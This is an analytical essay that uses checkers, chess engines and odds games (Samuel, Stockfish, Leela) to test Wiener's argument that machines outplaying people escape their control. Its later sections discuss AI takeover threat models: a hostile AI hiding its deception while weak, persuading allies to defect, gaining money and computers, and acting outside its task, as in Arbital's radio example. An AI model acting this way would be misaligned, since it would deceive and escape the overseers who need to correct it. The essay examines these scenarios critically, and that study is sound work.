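The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*, he reported that checkers programs could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He inferred that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. Good amateurs could still beat these programs, so his argument did not depend on superhuman performance.

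Wiener argued that people may be unable to step in before a machine acts, even if they can in principle understand any machine they build, because understanding it may take them far longer than the machine takes to act. In the same way, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he can stop. Wiener was arguing against the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. People took this to mean that a machine's makers can always step in and change what it does, so they dismissed the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

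### How Samuel's program learned

The checkers programs came from IBM, where Arthur Samuel had been working on the game since the early 1950s. In a 1959 paper, Samuel described two ways his program learned. Both relied on a minimax search that looked at least three moves ahead.

In the simpler method, the program stored positions it had met, each with the score its search had produced. If a later search looked three moves ahead and reached a position whose stored score came from another three-move search, the result was as good as looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, the program played good openings and recognised many winning and losing endings early, but its middle game improved little. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

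The other method changed how the program scored positions. The score was a sum of terms, each a measurement of the board multiplied by a weight. Suppose one measurement favours the program and adds 6 points, while another favours the opponent and subtracts 2, for a score of 4. At its next turn, the program searches ahead and gets a score of 7. The earlier score was too low, which suggests that the first measurement should have more weight and the second less. The program kept a running record of how well each measurement agreed with such corrections and used it to set the weights.

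The program used 16 measurements at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied, and it regularly replaced the least useful ones. It practised by playing against itself as Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted the weights it gave the measurements after every move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout a game and copied Alpha's if Alpha won. After Alpha had lost three times, the program usually set Alpha's leading weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck on a poor strategy.

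Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than the person who had programmed it. That result is little evidence of how well it would play against anyone else. Fairly good amateurs who tried the program during one series of tests called it "tricky but beatable", and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a corner.

The program's famous win over Robert Nealey in 1962 does not show much more. In an analysis quoted by the University of Alberta, Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, says Nealey lost because he moved the last piece guarding his back row. The program later weakened its own back row and gave him a chance to draw, which he missed. Samuel missed it too, and in his notes on the game he called the program's blunder a masterstroke. In a rematch by post the following year, Nealey won one game and drew five.

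Samuel's note supports part of what Wiener said, since Samuel could not always tell his own program's good moves from its bad ones. But he had plenty of control in another sense, because the program frequently printed its leading weights and he could suspend the learning, restore an earlier state or change the search depth by hand.

### Samuel's reply and Ashby's question

Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He added that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. He also defended the assumption Wiener had attacked, that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in, "Wiener to the contrary", apart from the occasional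 malfunction (quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*).

Samuel did not change his mind. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that the field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Looking back in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he called Wiener's concern with the dangers of automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

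In his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?", the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had already considered whether more can come out of a machine than its designer puts in. According to a later editor of his papers, Ashby answered that a machine can show more design than its designer gave it if the designer lets it use information from its own experience. The designer and the environment then design the machine together.

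Ashby explained how this works in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956). Suppose he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green selects one of two possibilities, which is one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. Ashby has caused the number to be selected, but his secretary has done most of the selecting.

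Samuel's program also did much of its own selecting. Samuel chose the list of measurements, but the program set their weights from its experience of play. After 13 or 14 games in one series, it was clear that many weights had started with the wrong sign, so the program had been counting advantages as drawbacks or the reverse. The corrected weights contained information that Samuel had not put in, and to that extent he was wrong about what can come out of a machine.

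Samuel was right that his checkers program did not acquire a purpose of its own, though it found strategies that he had not supplied. He fixed the rule that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent, and he did not let the program change it. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of that term in the program's scoring, it would have played "give-away" checkers, and practice would only have made it better at giving its pieces away.

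Finding such strategies also does not mean that a machine has escaped control. Ashby's secretary can find phone numbers that he does not know, but he can still tell her not to call them.

### The argument in steps

Wiener did not set out his argument formally, but it has roughly these steps:

1. The machine outplays us.
2. We cannot foresee its moves.
3. It acts faster than we can review what it does.
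4. Therefore we cannot correct it in time.

A modern chess engine is a better test of this argument than Samuel's program because it satisfies the first three steps more fully. It beats every human player, and though people can guess some of its moves, such as recapturing a queen, nobody can foresee them all. A person looking at one position every second, day and night, would need almost 16 years to review the positions that Stockfish can examine in one second on the fastest hardware.

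Yet the conclusion is false, because the engine's owner can close the app in the middle of a game. The argument is therefore invalid as it stands.

The argument seems to work because "correct" can mean two things. People usually cannot correct an engine's move by finding a better one, but they can correct the engine itself by stopping it or changing its settings. Control requires only the second kind of correction, which takes no skill at chess. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) noted, ten years before Wiener's article, that a chess machine might well defeat its designer but that the designer could easily weaken its play.

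The engine's speed is harmless because it makes one move and then waits for a reply, and the position on the board does no harm in the meantime. Speed becomes dangerous only when a machine's actions have effects that build up while people are still working out what is happening.

### Unpredictable moves and a predictable result

Recent writers on AI risk agree with Wiener that people cannot foresee a stronger player's moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls this *Vingean unpredictability*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Their argument is that anyone who could always predict where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. Since hardly anyone plays that well, hardly anyone can always predict its moves.

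The argument proves only that weaker players cannot predict every move unaided. Someone with a second copy of an engine can often use it to work out what the first will do, as the program that learned to beat KataGo did.

The result of a game is much easier to predict than the moves. If Anyone Builds It's *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page on the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, puts the point in terms of Carlsen. The main prediction that follows from his being smarter than you at chess is that he will defeat you. By the Elo formula, a mid-level player rated 1600 can expect about one point in 1,100 games against Carlsen at his August 2026 rating. An onlooker of the same strength could get most of Carlsen's moves wrong and still name the winner almost every time. (The page adds that Carlsen would probably win even if he started without a rook, a claim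 that belongs to the next section.)

The page applies this, together with the idea of efficiency, to people's plans for outwitting a hostile superintelligence, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play".

Predicting the result requires knowing what the player is trying to achieve. Anyone who expected Samuel's program to hold on to its pieces would have been wrong in every game once he reversed that one sign. In chess, the rules supply the goal and make the two players opponents. Making the same prediction about an AI system and the people who use it assumes that the system is pursuing a goal that conflicts with theirs. Such systems might exist, but chess results are not evidence that they do.

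The prediction also assumes that the weaker side has no special knowledge of the stronger side's weaknesses. Pelrine had such knowledge of KataGo, so its general superiority at Go was a poor predictor of the result when they played.

### Rich domains

The harm an unpredictable move can do depends on which moves are possible. A *rich domain* is too large for people to search for all the best strategies, and they cannot easily use its known rules to exclude outcomes. An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot anticipate all the strategies it might use. Arbital's examples suggest comparing three settings.

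| Setting | Can people find all the best strategies? | What can people rule out? |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe on an abstract board | Yes | Losing to anyone, if they play correctly |
| Chess on an abstract board | No | Anything worse than losing the game |
| Chess in a real room | No | Very little |

A chess engine playing on an abstract board can surprise people, but the worst it can do is checkmate them. A player in a real room has many more options. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists bribing the referee, switching pieces while the opponent is not looking, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. The player might also get what winning would have brought, such as the prize money, in some other way.

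By this standard, tic-tac-toe in a real room is a richer domain than chess on an abstract board. Arbital gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

Such examples show that a room allows more actions than a board game's rules do, but not that every player can take them. A person can bribe a referee because she knows what a referee is and can speak to him. Stockfish searches only legal chess moves, so moving its computer into a tournament hall gives it nothing new to try. A physical connection doesn't guarantee a usable option either. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but Arbital acknowledges that nobody expects an AI to use that pull.

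How rich a domain is for a machine depends on what the machine can represent and do. A chess engine is so narrow that its owner can be confident it will not bribe anyone, but the owner of an AI agent that plays chess on a computer with access to email cannot be confident of this.

An agent may also be hard to anticipate without being cleverer than people, for example because it searches a part of the possibilities that people handle badly. If an agent relies on facts that people do not know, they may not recognise its strategy as a good one even after seeing it, which Arbital calls *strong* cognitive uncontainability. People in the eleventh century would have understood a plan to cool a house with river water, but they could not have told from a drawing of an air conditioner that it would work. Chess engines have no advantage of this kind, because the rules contain no undiscovered facts of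 nature and a player who is shown a forced checkmate can check every line of it, given enough time.

Arbital is more cautious about the real world than in its examples. It proposes assigning at least a one-in-three probability that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are about as limited as those of a system that only reports whether mathematical statements have proofs.

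An agent that is uncontainable in this sense may still be easy to switch off. Almost nobody could anticipate Deep Blue's strategies, but IBM retired it after the match.

### Losing control of a machine that has no will

Wiener's best examples do not depend on superior play. In one, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. The factory does not outwit or resist him, and he could have shut it down on any day of those six months if he had known he needed to. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient cannot stand, even though his muscles may work perfectly, because he cannot sense his body's position.

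In the simplest case, the damage is the rate at which the machine does harm multiplied by the time people take to notice and stop it. If the factory makes 1,000 unsaleable bottles a day, a delay of 180 days leaves 180,000 of them and ruins the owner. A chess engine on a phone runs far faster than the factory, but its rate of harm is zero, so the delay does not matter.

Samuel's reply does not answer this example, because the example does not require the factory to have a will. The owner asked for as many bottles as possible when he wanted as much profit as possible, and the factory did what he asked. Wiener had already raised this worry in a 1949 draft article for The New York Times, quoted by Pessimists Archive, in which he predicted that machines would do what people ask and not what they ought to ask. In 1952, in a paper that Samuel later reviewed, he wrote that the danger came from "our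 own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than from any independent will. If a machine's intentions all come from its programmer's instructions, as Samuel insisted, then a careless instruction is dangerous.

Wiener weakened his case by also comparing machines to slaves. He thought that clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must often have dominated their masters, because complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Samuel's objection succeeds here, because a slave has interests of his own and Wiener gave no reason to think that a checkers program acquires any by getting better at checkers. The slave comparison is still closer to the plot of the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), which Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) describes as the story of a computer that takes over the world and enslaves humanity.

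Wiener's other main example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons, which he thought people were quite likely to use. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the war game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win under those rules even if the country does not survive. A chess engine does not have this problem, because a win under the rules is what its owner wants. Samuel considered definite, known rules a requirement for his kind of study, and he regretted that many economically important problems do not have them.

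Neither the factory nor the war machine has to outplay people, and a chess engine that outplays everyone remains under its owner's control. Anyone who argues that superior play leads to loss of control therefore needs further premises, such as that the machine's actions have lasting effects outside the game (a later section examines these). Superior play can still make a mistaken goal more harmful. If a machine is mistakenly set to play give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose all one's pieces, a poor player may fail and keep most of them, but a strong one will get rid of them all.

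## Whether better play makes up for fewer resources

The website that predicts Carlsen would beat its readers adds that he would probably win even if he started without a rook. Chess players have long used such handicaps, called odds, to make games between unequal opponents worth playing. Odds games also measure how much missing material a lead in skill can make up for. Each handicap has a *break-even rating*, at which a person would score half the points against an engine playing with that handicap. If an engine without one knight breaks even with players rated 2600, its better play makes up for the missing knight against anyone rated lower.

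Writers on AI have used these games to argue about a conflict between people, who have most of the world's resources, and a more intelligent AI system with very few.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 at its strongest Lichess setting, which gave it one second per move. He put his own rating at about 1100 and the engine's at 3549, and calculated that he would win about one game in 1.3 million on equal terms.

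| Stockfish starts without | Games he describes | Win rate he reports | Rating he would need to do as well on equal terms (his estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A queen | 10 | 90% | 3900 |
| Two bishops | 4 | 50% | 3549 |
| A rook | About 50 | 2% | 2750 |

At queen odds he avoided gross blunders and traded pieces whenever he could. By the piece values that beginners learn, each side normally starts with 39 points of material, so Stockfish had 30 without its queen and he had 30 per cent more. Once both sides had traded their bishops and knights, he had 27 points against 18, or 50 per cent more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left for tactics.

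By the same values, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but titotal lost about 20 games in a row at rook odds before he drew one, and played about 30 more before he won. He explains that a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so in the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs Leela's odds games, later estimated what each piece is worth at the start of the game. With one particular pawn counted as 1, a knight is worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. Two bishops are then worth 7, nearly as much as a queen, which fits the order of titotal's results. But the values don't simply add up, since Leela does much better without its queen than without both rooks, which also total 8.

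The numbers in the table are rough. Two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate from about 7 to 93 per cent. One win in 50 games implies a rating of about 2870 by the Elo formula, not 2750.

### The argument from an extra queen

The essay is a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity facing a superintelligent AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that discussing the details of the fight was pointless because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. But titotal points out that, by the same reasoning, Stockfish would have to beat him even when it starts without its queen, and it did not. He concludes that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome.

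He thinks people might have such an advantage if they discovered a hostile AI early. It would still depend on them for electricity and computers, and all the world's armed forces could combine against it. With enough resources, a less intelligent AI under human control might also defeat a more intelligent one.

He does not claim to know what would correspond to a queen. Thirty per cent more people would certainly not be enough, since generals have won battles against much larger armies. He also grants that secret information, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side.

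An advantage is also worth less to someone who cannot use it. As a child, titotal often lost to his father at queen odds because he blundered pieces. He quotes Kaufman's estimates of the gap in skill that an extra knight makes up for between two people:

| Stronger player's rating | Weaker player's rating | Gap that the knight makes up for |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
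| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

Kaufman estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster, and perhaps 50 points when the weaker player is an average eight-year-old. Carlsen is rated more than 1,200 points above a mid-level player rated 1600, so the website's claim about the missing rook is plausible for nearly all its readers.

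These estimates also raise a doubt about the experiment, because they suggest that Stockfish was making poor use of its skill. Adding the first three rows together suggests that a human master rated 2400 could give a player rated 1100 about three knights, which are worth about as much as a queen, and still break even. Stockfish is far stronger than any human master, yet it lost nine games out of ten to titotal when it lacked only the queen. Adding the rows is crude, however, and titotal may have underestimated his own rating.

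### Why a strong engine plays badly from a lost position

Stockfish's search evaluates each move as if the opponent will find the best reply. In an equal position, this keeps the engine from playing tricks that would fail against good play. In a lost position, every move fails against good play. The engine can then win only if the opponent makes a mistake, but its search does not look for moves that make mistakes likely.

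Suppose an engine playing without its queen has two possible moves. Move A trades bishops and leaves a simple position in which the engine has a 2 per cent chance of winning, whatever the reply. Move B sets a trap. If the opponent finds the right reply, the engine has no chance, but 30 per cent of players at this opponent's level miss it, and the engine then wins 60 per cent of the time. Minimax scores B at 0 and so selects A. Against this opponent, however, B wins 0.3 × 60 = 18 per cent of the time, nine times as often as A.

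The Lichess article *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between play that cannot be exploited and play that exploits a weak opponent. A player who chooses among the three options with equal probability cannot be exploited, but also cannot take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, random play breaks even on average. Always playing paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, but an opponent who noticed could beat it every time with scissors. A chess engine that gives odds has to take this kind of risk.

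### How Leela learned to give odds

The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero began by setting the engine to play as if its opponent were weaker. The project's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced a setting for this called *contempt*, which builds on the network's separate predictions for a win, a draw and a loss. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, the grandmaster Sadler describes how a user might set the opponent's rating 400 points lower, and Leela then plays more sharply to suit that gap.

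The team later trained networks specifically for odds games. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that this made Leela much stronger at giving odds than contempt alone did. Kolby McGowan, another contributor, explains in the same discussion that one network plays without a piece against a second network that imitates human players, and the two never swap colours. The new network therefore learns to predict strong play for one side and human play for the other, and its search can look for moves that people tend to miss. Training took between 100,000 and 500,000 games, but would have taken millions if the team had not started from an existing strong network.

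Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, reports that Leela's play in odds games improved with more simulations up to a point, then got worse. The longer it searched, the better the replies it found for the opponent, until it was again planning for an opponent who makes no mistakes. The team had to limit the search to about 800 simulations per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

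Joshi's solution, *search contempt*, limits how well the imagined opponent can play. The search works as usual on Leela's own turns, but on the opponent's turns it does so only for a fixed number of simulations. After that, it chooses the opponent's replies at random, in the proportions in which it had tried them up to that point, however good or bad they turn out to be.

Suppose Leela is considering a trap, and the search freezes after ten simulations of the opponent's replies. Values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

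| Opponent's reply | Simulations before the freeze | Value to Leela after a deeper search |
|---|---|---|
| Natural capture | 6 | +0.8 |
| Quiet retreat | 3 | +0.2 |
| The only move that refutes the trap | 1 | −0.9 |

An ordinary search would eventually send nearly all its simulations to the refutation and value the trap at about −0.9. Search contempt values it at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45, so Leela sets the trap. Leela can still search its own moves to any depth, which helps it punish the natural capture.

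Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against the same opponent.

| Simulations per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Joshi does not report the number of games or identify the opponent, but adds that the change raised the ratings of Leela's odds versions by about 150 points in online games against people.

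Search contempt can also backfire. When Joshi used it in a game on equal terms, freezing replies after only five simulations, it pushed a pawn because the network rated the resulting position as about level. The position's value was actually −0.82, and a strong opponent would have won from there. McGowan describes a newer version that divides its search between ordinary search and the frozen replies to prevent most such blunders. With a long enough search, it still ends up rejecting the moves that set traps.

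### Matches against grandmasters

Before 2023, according to Joshi, the best engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving them odds. The grandmasters in the next table are all rated far above 2000. *Classical* games last for hours. In *rapid* chess each player has roughly 10 to 60 minutes for the game, and in *blitz* only a few minutes.

| Date | Opponent | Leela starts without | Time limit | Leela's score | Opponent's score |
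|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | A knight | Rapid and blitz | 3 | 7 |
| Late 2024 | Awonder Liang | A knight | Rapid and blitz | 9½ | 4½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | A knight | Classical | 3½ | 4½ |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | A knight | Blitz | 14 | 2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | A rook | Blitz | 9½ | 4½ |

Navara played Leela with its contempt setting on but without a specially trained network. Benjamin, a former United States champion aged 60, had an hour for each game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela replied at once. According to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, he won the first two games by locking the pawns in symmetrical formations, which engines have long handled poorly. In the sixth and seventh games he was ahead in material but repeated moves to draw, which protected his lead in the match.

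Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, expected rook odds to help him much more than knight odds had, and was surprised to lose again. His two blitz scores imply that the rook was worth about 210 rating points more to him than the knight, though with so few games the true figure could be quite different. He also drew a match at queen odds in *bullet* chess, which allows about a minute per player.

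Kaufman disagrees with a forum member who thought these versions of Leela would do badly against other engines. Part of Leela's method is to avoid even trades, which makes sense against any opponent, because a side behind by 9 to 8 is better off than one behind by 5 to 4. Titotal used the same principle in reverse when he traded pieces with Stockfish.

### The Jerusalem match

On 29 November 2025, nineteen strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela over the internet. Each player had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move. The organisers offered prize money for wins and draws and could watch for cheating. Leela played at blitz speed and handled up to twelve games at once on one of Kaufman's home computers. It started without a rook in 31 games, of which it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

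Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives a *performance rating* of 2321, the rating at which the Elo formula would predict this score. Leela scored 18 + 8 × ½ = 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent. Solving the Elo formula for the rating gap gives

gap = 400 × log₁₀(score / (1 − score)) = 400 × log₁₀(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 155

Leela's opponents had an average FIDE rating of 2166, and adding 155 points gives 2321. With only 31 games, the uncertainty is about 120 points either way. Twelve of the 17 players who received rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players' ratings often lag behind their ability, so the true figure may be higher.

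Leela did better, at 2417, against titled players. It plays as if its opponents were strong enough to score half the points at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and many of them lose.

Nobody beat Leela with a Lichess accuracy below 97 per cent, while some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. The post concludes that winning with an extra rook takes near-perfect play. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the winners were well ahead for most of the game, when the accuracy formula deducts very little for each mistake. The losers' scores are more informative, because those players made only a few serious mistakes, which were enough to lose the advantage of a rook.

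### More time to think

Kaufman compared these games with 59 blitz games that Leela had played at rook odds against grandmasters ranked in the world's top 50.

| Time for the human player | Opponents' average rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

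The difference between blitz and classical is 588 points. In a 60-move game, the classical player has two hours and the blitz player has five minutes, so the classical player has 24 times as long. That is about 130 points for each doubling of the time. Some of the difference may be due to the opponents, since Leela tends to perform better against stronger players.

Extra time helps the person more than the engine because the person starts with a winning position and mainly has to avoid mistakes. At 78, for example, Kaufman usually loses to Leela at queen odds in blitz but wins when he has more time.

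In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent started without one knight. With three minutes per player, Leela took more than 86 per cent of the points in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. A win against Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so this added over a minute. After several more days Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize by 20 points to 14. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that nobody else reached an even score, and that the runner-up, Felix Xie, lost by 25 to 32.

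Xiong's margin is small enough that he and Leela may have been evenly matched. He had lost to it on his first day, and he said that many earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped him. For the next challenge, Kaufman chose two-knight odds, a slightly larger handicap, and expected that winning would again take a player of Xiong's class.

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) objected that blitz games prove nothing because people make careless errors at that speed, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players are hard to recruit for long games and that cheating is harder to detect in them. He agreed that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. He also said that people usually lose because they both blunder and are gradually outplayed, though at full queen odds they usually make one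 fairly obvious blunder.

Whittington's objection is a good reason not to apply the blitz ratings to slower chess, but it does not explain the results in Jerusalem, where masters with an extra rook lost most of their games despite having up to two hours for each. Kaufman now estimates that the break-even rating in classical chess is about 2400 for rook odds and 2600 for knight odds. However, he helps to develop the engine, and his estimate for knight odds is based on few games.

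### What chess can tell us about the handicap

Titotal was right that no chess player, however intelligent, can overcome a large enough handicap. Even a perfect player could not win with only a king, because a lone king cannot deliver checkmate. Benjamin, Xiong and the five winners in Jerusalem also beat a much stronger player with far smaller advantages than that.

But he and many stronger players misjudged how large the handicap had to be. A queen was more than enough for a player rated 1100 against Stockfish 14. By December 2025, a person needed to be close to international master level to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz. The gap is more than 1,000 rating points, although the comparison is inexact because titotal does not say how long he took over his moves. Engines were already superhuman at ordinary chess when he played. They improved at odds mainly because programmers adapted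 them to look for human mistakes. An experiment whose opponent does not try to exploit people's weaknesses will therefore overstate how safe a given advantage is.

Leela also had a kind of practice that an AI system in a real conflict might lack. Its networks learned from hundreds of thousands of games that started from the same handicap and ended with a definite result. An AI system could study many records of human behaviour, but nobody has a reliable simulator in which it could practise a conflict with humanity 400,000 times. People would also lack practice, and Xiong lost on his first day.

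Leela's results fell by hundreds of points when the human players had more time, which suggests that people gain a lot if they can slow a conflict down. In chess the rules guarantee them that time, because the engine has to wait for their move. One reader commenting on titotal's essay argued that a real AI would act so much faster than people that they would seem like plants to it. If so, people would have to find a way to slow the AI down to get that extra time.

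In another comment on the essay, a reader doubted that people would detect a hostile AI in time, because detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence and such an AI would not reveal itself while it was weak. Chess offers no evidence on this point, because both players see the missing queen before the first move, and neither can prepare in secret or delay the game until the forces are more equal.

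A chess player cannot recruit allies or buy more pieces. In a conflict with an AI, people might have most of the world's governments and some well-controlled AI systems on their side, though the AI might persuade some of them to defect. A player who starts without a rook is missing it for the whole game, but an AI that could earn money and rent more computers might begin with almost nothing and have much more a year later, so the size of either side's advantage would depend on when the conflict started.

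## What loss of control requires besides winning

The argument from superior play to loss of control becomes more plausible with five further premises:

- The machine is better than people at skills that bear on control, such as persuasion and hacking.
- What it does has lasting effects outside the game.
- It has aims that conflict with those of the people in charge of it.
- Its planning still gives it an advantage over months or years, in a world that is hard to predict.
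- Its lead is large enough to overcome people who have AI systems of their own, along with most of the world's money and authority.

Some disasters don't require all five. Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner without having any aims or plans. The stronger claim, that a machine could keep control while people were trying to take it back, requires the full list.

### Skills that bear on control

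In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed several "cognitive superpowers" that an AI system might develop: hacking, technology research, economic productivity, social manipulation, planning towards distant goals, and improving AI systems, including itself. In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman went through this list in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* and asked whether such skills would put a machine in charge.

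They regard hacking, research and productivity as the skills of engineers, scientists and middle managers, whom leaders employ. A machine could excel at all three and still work for somebody. That seems right for research but less so for hacking, because a hacker can take access that no employer granted. They also argue that if better AI comes mainly from more computing power, a machine could not improve itself much by rewriting its own code and would first have to acquire more computers.

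Barak and Edelman were sceptical about manipulation. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps.

Later evidence counts against them here. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it with either a human persuader or an AI system in a text chat of about 14 minutes, and rate it again. The table shows how far opinions moved towards the persuader's side, compared with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

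| Human persuaders | Shift, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

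Most of AI's lead over the debaters seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. People who can slow such a system down therefore lose much less to it, just as chess players do better with more time against an engine that gives them odds.

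Persuading people to change their opinions about policy or give to charity also falls short of gaining control. The experiments do not show that AI could persuade an engineer to leave a dangerous system running.

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects machines to gain less in most fields than they did in chess. In slides published by the World Bank, he distinguishes three limits on human ability. Computing ability limits people at chess, the nature of the task limits them at writing, and a lack of knowledge limits them at medical research. More computing power directly removes only the first limit. Persuasion by text now looks more like chess than one might have expected, since the debaters' main limit was how fast they could produce arguments.

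In 2025 Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests (quoted by a reader on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil). A reply called *AI is Not Normal Technology* says these predictions are already false or soon will be. That verdict is premature for persuasion. Someone persuaded to give to Save the Children has less money afterwards but may have done exactly what she wanted, so her donation doesn't show that she acted against her own interests.

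### Whether a savant is enough

A machine might need only a few of these skills. Stockfish wins nearly every chess game even though it misjudges fortresses. Similarly, a system that excelled at hacking and persuasion might be hard to control even if it was bad at most other things.

Sotos argues that savants, which surpass people in only one or a few domains, deserve more concern than superintelligence because malicious people can already use them. He expects software that excels only at biotechnology to arrive before a superintelligence, which would have to excel at biotechnology and much else.

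He supports this with a calculation. Suppose that N people are able to end civilisation and that each of them, independently, has a probability P of doing so in any year. Civilisation then survives for t years with probability (1 − P)^(N × t). Setting this to one half gives the median survival time:

t = ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P))

If N is 3,000 and P is one in a million, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that is as likely to end civilisation as each of these people raises N to 3,001 and reduces the median by only 28 days.

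The result depends on the machine being no more dangerous than one person. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which he treats as equivalent to 50,000 more such people. By his formula, the median then falls from 231 years to about 13. He answers that a world with 50,000 such people is more likely than such a machine, and closer in time. He may be right, but his formula does not support that forecast.

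Sotos's argument also concerns misuse rather than loss of control. Savants may be the more urgent problem, as he believes, but someone who uses one to kill millions of people has complete control of it.

### Acting outside the game

Sotos also makes a distinction that is more useful here, between a *central system*, which has some degree of intelligence, and the *peripheral systems* through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories and words. Without peripheral systems, even a very clever intelligence can't harm anyone, but an ordinary one can do enormous harm if its peripheral systems are powerful. Stalin was not superintelligent, but through the Soviet security services he had about a million people killed in 1937 and 1938, something Sotos remarks he could not have done in Switzerland.

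A chess engine can output only moves. A language model without tools can output words, which have an effect if somebody acts on them. An AI agent with tools can also run programs, use websites and send messages, so it works in what Arbital calls a rich domain.

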